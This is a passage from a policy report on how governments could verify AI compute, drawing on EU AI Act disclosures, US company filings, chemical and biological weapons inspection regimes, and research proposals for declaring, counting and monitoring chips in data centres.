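These powers apply to the company that provides the model. The act does not require an independent cloud provider such as CoreWeave to disclose what a customer rented, and it gives the AI Office no clear power to compel disclosure. The Office could, however, ask the developer for its cloud invoices as further information, and then ask the cloud provider to confirm them voluntarily.

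Suppose a developer declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and produces invoices for 20 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak, that comes to:

20 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two figures agree. If the invoices showed 60 million hours, the Office would have good reason to ask about the extra hours, though the developer might have used them for experiments or for answering users' queries. Invoices from a second provider could be missing, and the Office would not know to ask for them.

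The energy database could provide another check when the training took place in the EU. At 700 watts each, the chips in this example would use 14 gigawatt-hours. If the computers at the declared site used only 10 gigawatt-hours all year, the declaration would be false. But the Commission collects the energy data to rate sustainability, and the confidentiality clause covering the data might prevent the AI Office from using it this way in a dispute. If Google trained a model in its own European data centre, it would also be reporting both sets of figures itself.

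Other governments receive none of the compute figures that developers give the AI Office. A ministry in Beijing can learn from the AI Act's public threshold, but it cannot see the supporting documentation, just as it could not have seen the reports proposed in the abandoned US drafts of 2024.

### What US investors get to read

Securities law requires companies listed in the United States to publish quarterly and annual accounts. They usually also have to report a major contract outside their ordinary business within four working days. Anyone can read the filings for free. Independent auditors check the annual financial statements, and investors can sue over false ones, so some of this information is better verified than anything in the European database.

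CoreWeave's prospectus of March 2025 is unusually informative for a cloud provider. The company had more than 250,000 Nvidia chips in 32 data centres at the end of 2024, with about 360 MW of power in use and 1.3 GW under contract. Its two largest customers paid 77 per cent of its $1.9 billion revenue that year, with Microsoft alone paying 62 per cent. Customers had committed to a further $15.1 billion of services. OpenAI then signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion, which CoreWeave added to the prospectus before the share sale.

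The chip count and the power figure support each other, because 360 MW divided by 250,000 chips is about 1.4 kW per chip, a plausible amount for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling. If all the chips were H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days, they could perform:

250,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

No single training run would have come near this figure, since the chips were spread over 32 sites and several customers. The prospectus doesn't separate training from other work, or show whether Microsoft used its share itself or passed it on to a developer. The auditors had checked the revenue and the largest customers' shares of it, but the chip count appears in the description of the business, which is outside the audited accounts.

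Oracle's filings disclose larger sums in less detail. In June 2025 the company disclosed a cloud contract that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, but it did not name the customer. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. By the end of November 2025, Oracle had $523 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It had also committed to $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years.

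A foreign government can use the financial commitments in US company filings to learn about planned capacity well before the buildings open, which it can't do through inspections. But these commitments are sums of money, so they measure computing capacity only indirectly. Oracle's contracted revenue includes ordinary business software, and a customer that runs out of money may never use the capacity it ordered.

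Anthropic, a buyer of compute, filed a registration statement in 2026 for a sale of shares. Such a statement has to describe the company's major purchase commitments and the risks of relying on a few suppliers. Anthropic had already announced two large deals in late 2025. In October it said it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, and in November it committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. The Google announcement is much more useful for estimating compute. The Microsoft announcement gave no time period, so an analyst could not tell whether the $30 billion was for a very large cluster for three years or a moderate one for ten.

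A company that has to file a contract can black out passages that are immaterial to investors and that it treats as confidential. It doesn't need the regulator's permission first, although officials can ask to see the full text. CoreWeave redacted customer contracts in this way. A foreign defence ministry would care a great deal about some details that may be immaterial to investors, such as whether Oracle's chips are in Texas or Malaysia. US accounting rules also require a company to disclose how much it earned from any customer that provides at least 10 per cent of its revenue, but the company doesn't have to name the customer.

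Suppliers that sell no securities to the public may file nothing. G42, Humain and Huawei are in this group, although Huawei publishes annual accounts voluntarily. Alibaba files in the United States because its shares trade in New York, but its filings need not include a chip count. Securities law therefore gives Beijing a fairly good view of American companies' spending but gives Washington only a patchy view of Chinese companies' spending. This imbalance results from how companies raise money, not from negotiation between the two governments.

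### What suppliers are protecting

The harm from disclosing this information varies greatly by type, but suppliers often call all of it commercially sensitive, and the European clause treats it the same way.

| Information | Who could suffer, and how | Would delay, rounding or aggregation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | The supplier, when rivals undercut it or other customers demand the same terms | Yes; old or average prices are much less useful in negotiations |
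| Customer's identity | The customer, whose plans become visible; the supplier, if a rival approaches that customer | Delay helps with plans, but not if the name could trigger export restrictions |
| Capacity | The supplier and its largest customers, when rivals learn how fast they are expanding | Usually, unless one company holds most of the total |
| Site layout | The supplier, if rivals copy its design; everyone using the site, if attackers study it | Very little, because buildings change slowly |
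| Security details | Everyone with data or models at the site, through theft or sabotage | No |

A government that wants to know how much training compute a rival has needs only the capacity figure, so a declaration can leave out prices, layouts and security details. Microsoft's objection to releasing bandwidth figures is therefore a weak argument against releasing a total number of chips. Inspections are different because inspectors see the layout.

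Disclosing only capacity or only price is harder than the table suggests, because a reader who knows the revenue and one of the two can calculate the other. Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, or about $1.2 billion. That would have paid for some 68,000 chips running all year at $2 per chip-hour, or half as many at $4. CoreWeave keeps the number of chips secret by not disclosing the price. If a government published the number Microsoft rented, competitors could calculate the average price it paid. Publishing one total for all of CoreWeave's customers would prevent this calculation for any single customer.

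Names are the hardest information to disclose. An American developer might accept having its supplier named a year later, after it has released the model and competitors have guessed most of the details. Delay doesn't help a Chinese developer that rents through a foreign subsidiary, because under the November rule it could lose its chips whenever the name came out. The supplier could report only the customer's country, but in a small market even that might identify the company.

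Delaying disclosure works better for capacity. CoreWeave's rivals would have wanted to know in early 2024 where it planned to build, but by March 2025 the company was willing to say publicly how many chips it had. Because new data centres take a year or more to build, a six-month delay would matter little to a worried government. A delay would be less acceptable during a crisis, or if suppliers could move many chips within weeks.

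### When a national total describes one company

Aggregation protects companies' confidential data only if the total covers enough companies. For the European database, the Commission publishes average efficiency for a type or size of data centre only if at least three sites are in the category, but this rule doesn't cover national totals. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had a single reporting site, so their national totals are one data centre's confidential figures. Latvia's total, for example, was 0.70 MW of rated demand, 6.3 gigawatt-hours of energy and 60 cubic metres of water. Anyone who finds out which of the country's estimated 25 data centres reported can match these figures to it.

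A minimum of three companies would still not be enough. Suppose a country publishes a total of 100,000 AI chips, held by three suppliers:

| Supplier | Chips |
|---|---|
| A | 90,000 |
| B | 6,000 |
| C | 4,000 |

B subtracts its own chips from the total and concludes that A has at most 94,000, which is within 5 per cent of the true number. If the total rises to 130,000 the next year and B knows that neither it nor C has bought anything, B learns the exact size of A's expansion. For this reason, many statistical offices withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure too closely.

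The country could publish a band instead, such as 80,000 to 160,000 chips. B would then know only that A had no more than 154,000, and the increase from 100,000 to 130,000 would not show. A joint total with neighbouring countries would also hide A's share, unless A were the largest supplier in those countries too.

This protection makes verification harder. An outsider can check a reported total of 100,000 chips fairly closely against export records, but almost any set of records would be compatible with the band. To solve this, two governments could exchange exact totals in confidence and publish only the bands, if each trusted the other not to pass the figures to its own companies. The European experience suggests that suppliers would doubt a promise of confidentiality.

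## How chemical plants and biological laboratories came to be declared

In the 1980s chemical companies worried, as data-centre operators do now, that officials would fail to keep their figures secret. Foreign inspectors have nevertheless visited private chemical plants thousands of times since 1997. Biotechnology companies raised similar fears in the 1990s, and the attempt to open their sites to inspectors collapsed in 2001. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons may be more relevant to compute suppliers than the nuclear safeguards that most proposals for inspecting AI borrow from, because so many of the sites belong to private companies.

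### From the company to the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans chemical weapons altogether, but many of their ingredients also go into plastics, inks and pesticides. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance, therefore monitors civilian industry as well as armies.

Companies report to a national authority rather than directly to the OPCW. Every member state must set up such an authority and pass laws that bind companies on its territory. In Britain, the energy department, DESNZ, fills this role under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain declares the past year's activities to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, and its plans for most listed chemicals at least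 60 days before the next year begins. If a company adds to its plans, the state must declare the addition at least five days before the work starts.

The treaty puts chemicals on three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and for ordinary industry. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals and might be converted to make weapons. This category leaves out pure hydrocarbons and explosives, according to NACWC, India's national authority, which means that many oil refineries fall outside it. NACWC's *Thresholds* gives the inspection thresholds for industrial plants.

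| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 g, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2: some legitimate uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
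| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides and solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes at one plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. A small company that falls between the two must therefore declare its site to the OPCW but need not expect inspectors.

### Choosing which plants to inspect

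The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025 (OPCW, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2025), an average of about 170 a year. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the member states, gives 241 a year as the normal number before the pandemic. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Around 5,000 declared sites are open to inspection, so at 241 inspections a year, inspectors would visit the average site about once in 20 years. They visit more often if a plant handles Schedule 2 chemicals, because the OPCW takes account of the risk each of these plants poses.

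For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, a computer picks the sites to inspect at random, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each plant. The state gets five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

The treaty also limits the number of these visits a country can receive in a year to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in the two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 sites can receive five visits, one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive 20, one for every 50. This protects the countries with the largest industries, and it would be a poor model for compute, because rivals worry most about the countries with the most chips.

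Declarations do not always arrive on time. The OPCW (2026) lists 72 states that submitted their declarations for 2025 by the 31 March 2026 deadline, including six with nothing to declare. The year before, 76 states met the deadline.

Routine inspections also cover only declared sites, so they can account accurately for a declared stockpile and still miss a secret programme. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified their destruction, but it could never verify that the declaration was complete. It also documented many chemical attacks after Syria joined, and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces.

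The treaty addresses undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory. The other state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No state has requested one. An accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a retaliatory request, so governments have preferred to ask questions in private. The right may still deter some cheating, but after almost 30 years without a request, a cheat could reasonably doubt that anyone would use it.

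### Protecting secrets during and after a visit

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield secrets unrelated to the inspection's purpose. In a challenge inspection the host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers and turn off instrument displays
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products of their breakdown, are present
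- ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them

A host that withholds full access has to make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way.

These limits weaken the inspection to different degrees. Suppose a site has 50 buildings, with illegal production hidden in one of them. If inspectors may enter only five and must choose at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If they may enter 20, the chance is 40 per cent. Restricting the analysis of samples protects the company's recipe and weakens the inspection much less, because inspectors still get a yes-or-no answer to their question.

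The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs how the information is handled afterwards. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements, see only what their work requires, and can lose their diplomatic immunity if they leak information. A separate commission handles disputes between a member state and the OPCW over breaches. In India, the inspection team's leader and an official sign the preliminary findings on site, and the plant gets a copy. According to NACWC, the final report arrives within ten days for comment, and officials treat it as highly protected.

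Other member governments can see a state's declarations under these confidentiality terms, whereas the European energy database withholds site data from other governments. The chemical arrangement is far better for confidence-building because it lets rival governments read the declarations while keeping company data from competitors.

### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

Governments negotiated the treaty in Geneva through the 1980s, and trade associations from the United States, western Europe and Japan advised them on definitions, thresholds and confidentiality. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for governments and companies, where industry representatives publicly supported a ban and offered to help make it work.

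The negotiators also tried out inspections before agreeing to them. From 1988, governments organised trial inspections at chemical plants and reported the results in Geneva. The United States held one at a commercial plant in West Virginia in 1989. Officials found out how much they could learn from ordinary production records, and companies found out which rooms and documents they needed to protect. Britain rehearsed challenge inspections at its own defence sites, which helped to shape managed access.

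The companies had good commercial reasons to cooperate. They made little or no money from chemical weapons, but being linked to them damaged their reputation, and governments were tightening export controls on the ingredients. The treaty also bans trade in Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American chemical industry group warned that its members could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in annual sales if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty days before it entered into force.

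Industry's support would probably not have produced a treaty so quickly on its own. The Cold War was ending, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their stockpiles, and Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s had shocked the public.

### What states report about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and now has 189 members. It has no equivalent of the OPCW, whose budget for 2026 is €82.9 million. An Implementation Support Unit serves the members, who decided in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff to four (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

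In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". They expanded the exchange in 1991 and have changed it only slightly since, in 2011. Each April, states are supposed to submit six forms:

- A: research centres, laboratories and biological defence programmes
- B: outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins
- C: the publication of research results
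- E: laws and regulations
- F: past offensive and defensive programmes
- G: vaccine production facilities

Form D, on contacts between scientists, was dropped in 2011. Form G deals most directly with industry, but it covers only vaccine makers, so a company that grows microbes in large tanks to make detergent enzymes does not appear on it.

A record 113 states, about 60 per cent of the membership, submitted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2024, and 108 had submitted them in 2025 by 12 September. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), a transcript of a meeting in Geneva, records the head of the convention's support unit saying that about 65 per cent of the 2025 returns were open only to other members. The number of states that had never submitted one had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35.

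Puscas, writing for UNIDIR before most of the recent increase in participation was visible, calls the returns "scant and inconsistent". Participation has improved, but the criticism of the returns' quality still applies. Suppose a state reports no significant changes for three years while its biotechnology companies announce several new plants. A foreign reader can't tell whether an official copied last year's form or is hiding something, and may end up more suspicious than if the state had submitted nothing. Puscas lists such mismatches with public information among the ways the system can lower trust. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also point to doubts about the returns' accuracy and to how little anyone analyses them.

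In a survey of about 60 national officials at a workshop in late 2024, only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other states' returns, and 29 per cent said they never did. This is perhaps the most discouraging finding in the record, because returns can reassure only the governments that read them.

Accounts differ on why states fail to report. Puscas thinks unwillingness is a bigger and more persistent obstacle than lack of capacity. Bhutan told the other members in August 2025 that the main obstacle was a lack of resources, according to CBW Events' report on the negotiations, *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). The recent rise in returns followed 55 training events, which supports Bhutan's view for at least some states. But the support unit's head also reported that officials in many countries have no legal authority to demand the necessary information from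 other bodies, and training can't give them that authority. Without a law like Britain's 1996 Act, which lets officials demand data from chemical companies, an official who wants data from a vaccine maker may have to rely on goodwill.

### Why the biological inspection protocol failed

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a legally binding protocol. The final draft would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production sites. Inspectors would have visited randomly selected declared sites and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes to the text would not make it acceptable.

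The American delegation argued that the protocol would not help the United States detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. It also worried about export controls, which several developing countries wanted to weaken in return for accepting inspections.

The argument that inspectors could not reliably detect a biological weapons programme was serious. A chemical arsenal of military value usually requires tonnes of material, but someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small vial within days or weeks. A laboratory can destroy the culture and disinfect the equipment before inspectors arrive. Legitimate vaccine research may also use the same organism as a weapons programme. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would have made cheating harder and riskier, even if they could not prove innocence. That seems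 right, but the benefit was modest and had to be weighed against the burden of admitting inspectors.

American drug companies strongly opposed random visits. A microbe that a company has spent years improving may be its most valuable secret, and because microbes reproduce, a visitor who left with a trace of it could grow more and use it to make the company's product. A sample from a chemical plant is rarely as useful to a competitor.

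Commercial secrecy mattered, but it probably did not decide the outcome. The draft let hosts protect confidential information, and European governments with large drug industries were willing to accept it. The United States also had secret defence work to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the government had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The Bush administration distrusted new arms control agreements, which made a compromise even less likely. If industry had been enthusiastic, Washington would have found it harder to refuse, but the security objections would have remained.

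Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decide by consensus, and CBW Events notes that without this rule the negotiating group could have continued, as a number of delegations wanted. Talks on verification resumed only after 2022. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), states had agreed on more than 90 per cent of a draft report by August 2026, including the whole part on confidence-building. They had not settled whether any verification measures discussed in future could be legally binding. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The process is fragile. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the members could not agree even on their programme of work or rules of procedure.

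### Would the chemical arrangement work for chips?

The chemical treaty had four advantages that the biological protocol largely lacked. Companies had something to gain, inspectors could measure chemicals in tonnes, national law required companies to report, and trial inspections had given companies some reason to believe that their secrets were safe. Compute suppliers resemble the chemical industry in only some of these respects.

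Chips are easier to count than chemicals because each chip has a serial number and stays in its rack for years, and a few companies design nearly all of the advanced ones. A chemical plant consumes its ingredients and loses some in the process, so its records never match its stock exactly. A treaty could copy the two chemical thresholds by requiring declarations above, say, 1,000 H100 equivalents and allowing routine inspections above 10,000. Smaller operators would fill in a form, and inspectors could concentrate on sites large enough for serious training.

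Use is much harder to declare in advance. The five days' notice for a change of plans suits a chemical plant, which may have to clean its pipes and fit different equipment first. But a cloud provider can reassign 10,000 chips from a bank to an AI developer in minutes, without anyone touching the machines. It could declare next year's hardware honestly without knowing who would be using it in a given month.

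Evidence of past activity also disappears faster from a data centre than from a chemical plant, where inspectors can sometimes find traces of a chemical long after production has ended. Once a customer's rental ends and the provider clears the chips' memory, nothing on the chips shows what they computed, so an inspector would depend on logs that the provider keeps. Disinfecting a biology laboratory can remove evidence in a similar way.

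A more fundamental difference is that nobody has banned frontier training. A chemical declaration helps to show that a company is not doing something almost every government has outlawed, and companies gave up little by agreeing to make declarations. But many customers rent chips specifically to train large models, and the US and Chinese governments want more of this training. A rival could judge a country's strength from a declaration of its chips, as it could from a list of its tanks, and would be no less alarmed if inspectors confirmed the number.

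States could give suppliers a commercial reason to cooperate by adapting the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trading certain chemicals with non-members. Countries would sell advanced chips freely only to other countries that declared theirs. This would appeal to a data-centre operator in Malaysia that now has to satisfy American export officials, but less to Huawei, which makes its own chips and would gain sales if foreign ones became harder to buy.

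A national law would be necessary in every case, but it is not enough, since many data centres ignored their legal duty to report to the European energy database. Trial inspections are probably what suppliers could copy soonest from the chemical experience. Without waiting for a treaty, a government could invite foreign experts to one commercial data centre, let them count the chips and read selected records, and then ask the operator whether the experts had learned anything they should not have.

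### Sharing through a common body, as satellite operators do

Companies can also exchange information while states argue, as satellite operators did during the stalled talks on outer space that Puscas cites. The governments' list of possible measures included notices of risky manoeuvres and visits to launch sites. In 2009 the satellite companies Intelsat, Inmarsat and SES founded the Space Data Association, which collects data on the positions and planned movements of members' satellites and warns members of possible collisions. Competitors give their data to the association under legal protections, so they do not have to share it directly with one another.

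Cloud providers could use a similar body to find training runs that a customer has split among several providers. Each provider would confidentially report how much compute its customers use, and the body would add up the figures for companies with the same ultimate parent. It would alert the providers only if a total passed an agreed threshold, and no provider would see another's customer list. This might also ease the antitrust problem that arises when competitors compare records directly.

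Cloud providers have less reason to join than satellite operators do, although a provider that unknowingly serves a front company may lose its supply of chips. Providers that make money from front companies would have strong reason to stay out. Chinese providers would be particularly hard to recruit as long as US officials could use a customer's name to cut off that customer's chips.

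## Proposals for declaring and inspecting AI data centres

No treaty requires companies to declare the chips in their data centres, but since 2024 several groups of researchers have proposed what such a declaration might contain and how inspectors could check it. Their proposals range from confidential reports on a company's computing capacity to a worldwide ban on large training runs.

### Four designs

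*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national laws that require companies to tell their own government about large data centres and training runs, much as the abandoned US drafts would have done. Auditors of the largest sites would later receive anonymised usage reports. To check these reports, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that the chip may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about the computation. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would align national rules and eventually send inspectors. Countries that did not comply would lose access to advanced chips.

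*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers how two rival governments could check each other's compliance when either might cheat. It covers ways to locate AI chips, show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that the results of model tests are genuine.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could be enough to verify compliance, so a violator would have to defeat several. The scheme covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months.

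The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the September 2024 US draft. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which helps to explain the low limit.

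| Proposal | What suppliers would do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Report large sites, chip transfers and usage; later admit inspectors | Assure governments that no large training run is secret or unsafe |
| Scher and Thiergart | Let inspectors count chips; keep records of what the chips do | Locate chips, or show that training stays below a limit |
| Baker and colleagues | Install monitoring devices or verifiable chips; let staff speak to inspectors | Check whatever rules states agree on |
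| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | Move chips to monitored sites and give inspectors continuing access | Stop progress towards superintelligence |

Belfield's early reports and Scher and Thiergart's methods for locating chips could serve as modest transparency measures, since they could show a government how many chips its rival has without restricting how those chips are used. The draft agreement, by contrast, is arms control and would end much of the business of companies that rent out chips for frontier training, so those companies would have far more reason to resist it.

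Belfield's agency has a different weakness as a confidence-building measure. Belfield thinks it would probably consist of US allies, without China, because of American fears of espionage and Chinese objections to export controls. It could then reassure the US government about Britain or Japan, but the US government is not very worried about either country.

### What each check would require

The proposals share most of their methods. The table lists these methods in the order inspectors would probably use them, with what each would cost a supplier.

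| Step | Burden on the supplier | What outsiders could learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and chips | An inventory with serial numbers | Capacity and location | Ready |
| Compare with sales records | Sellers and resellers report every transfer | Who bought which chips, and when | Feasible, but no complete register exists |
| Search for undeclared sites | None | A site's size and approximate power use | Usable for large sites, weak for small ones |
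| Visit | Escorts, access to the halls, perhaps cameras | Layout and equipment | Ready if the host agrees |
| Read outside signals | Meters on power cables | The type of work, and more if the meter is very fast | Tested in simulation and on single chips |
| Re-run samples of work | Stored copies of models, code and data | All of these, unless the checking site is secure | Unsolved technical problems |
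| Use protected hardware | New chips or added devices | Only the agreed fact, if the hardware is sound | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

### Balancing the chips

Inspectors could start with a register of chip transfers, which Belfield thinks could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Resellers would later add their own transfers, and whoever last held a missing chip would have to account for it. The burden would be small because these companies already track expensive hardware, but whoever kept a complete register could see each company's purchases.

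Take an invented country whose companies have received 100,000 AI chips. They have retired 2,000 and re-exported 5,000, so 93,000 should remain. The country's data centres declare 91,500, which leaves 1,500 missing. If all the missing chips were H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days, they would perform:

1,500 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

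This is slightly more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It is more than four times the limit in their draft agreement, but less than a twentieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in the US draft. The total also depends heavily on the chip model, and would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the missing chips were GB300s.

Chips can go missing without anyone cheating. Some may be in transit or under repair, and a technician may have scrapped others without recording it. The next table shows how an error in the expected stock of 93,000 chips changes the result, assuming the declared number is correct.

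| Error in the expected stock | Chips that could be missing | What they could perform in 90 days, if H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent (93 chips) | 1,407 to 1,593 | 4.3 to 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 0.5 per cent (465 chips) | 1,035 to 1,965 | 3.2 to 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2 per cent (1,860 chips) | 0 to 3,360 | 0 to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Inspectors can be sure that at least a thousand chips are unaccounted for if the accounts have an error of 0.5 per cent, but with an error of 2 per cent there may be none missing, or enough to train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An accusation based on the less accurate accounts could easily be false.

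How accurate the accounts need to be depends on which secret training runs the governments want to rule out. About 325 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors enforcing the draft agreement would have to account for all but 0.35 per cent of this country's chips. If a cheat could train for a whole year, 80 chips would be enough, and the accounts would have to balance to within 0.09 per cent. But a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, more than a third of the country's stock, and fairly crude accounts could rule that out. The best reason to begin with transparency about very large clusters is that ordinary sales records might already be accurate enough.

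### Looking for undeclared sites

The missing 1,500 chips could be in an undeclared building. Satellites can show large new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. These methods work without the supplier's help or consent, which makes them attractive to a suspicious government. The Institute for Progress points out that the other checks cannot work on unreported data centres.

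Finding a data centre is easier than showing what is inside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and calls this a likely undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. An electricity company can see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals can have similar loads, so power data and satellite images are more useful together. For example, a data centre may look like a warehouse from above but use far more electricity than a warehouse should.

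Small sites are much harder to find. A site with 1,500 H100s would need only about 2 MW, based on the 1.4 kW per chip that CoreWeave's figures imply. The same estimate puts the number of data centres above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and many ordinary businesses use that much power. Someone evading the rules could also split the chips among several buildings and train one model across them. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

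### Visiting a declared site

Inspecting data centres in person would not require any new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Location verification could do part of this remotely, but it relies on trusting each chip's secret key, whereas inspectors on site can read the serial number.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the chips. If an operator declares 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 1,000, inspectors who look for 50 randomly chosen serial numbers have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has sold only 100, they would have to look for about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Checking that many might take a day or two, and the operator would have to provide escorts and perhaps take some servers out of use.

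Inspections could mainly expose the layout of the site, especially how the operator cools and connects its servers. Managed access would reduce this risk, and Belfield proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine only randomly chosen chips or racks. Belfield still regards inspections as a long-term goal. The IAEA took 13 years from its founding to agree on a model text for inspections, and early US-Soviet arms control agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections.

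Inspectors could also interview engineers, and states could protect employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider both methods simple and nearly ready to use, but think they may not work. A few loyal employees may be able to keep a small project secret. Hiding a project that needs hundreds of people is harder, although an employee in an authoritarian country would take a great risk by reporting it.

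### Telling training from other work by its power use

A chip count shows how much computing an operator could do, but not what the chips are doing. Cloud providers can infer some of this from their own records, but a foreign inspector would want a measurement that the provider can't alter. Researchers tested several in 2026.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect AI training from the rhythm of a site's power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Because the rhythm drifts, the method is adapted from one that sonar operators use to follow a changing tone. It requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second, and inspectors could clamp this meter around the site's power cable.

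In simulations, the method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Under continuous monitoring, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day if inspectors treated each of the day's 288 five-minute periods separately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a full day of readings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run, they still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the best disguise they had found. Small-scale training with this disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model.

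In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took measurements from a single physical chip, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a very fast probe around its power supply and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

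In an earlier test, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the counters built into chips. This is cheaper because the operator installs nothing new, but an operator who controls the software can fake the readings or replay old ones.

| Test | Design | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site power, declared as inference | At least 96 per cent caught in five minutes | At least 87 per cent caught over a day |
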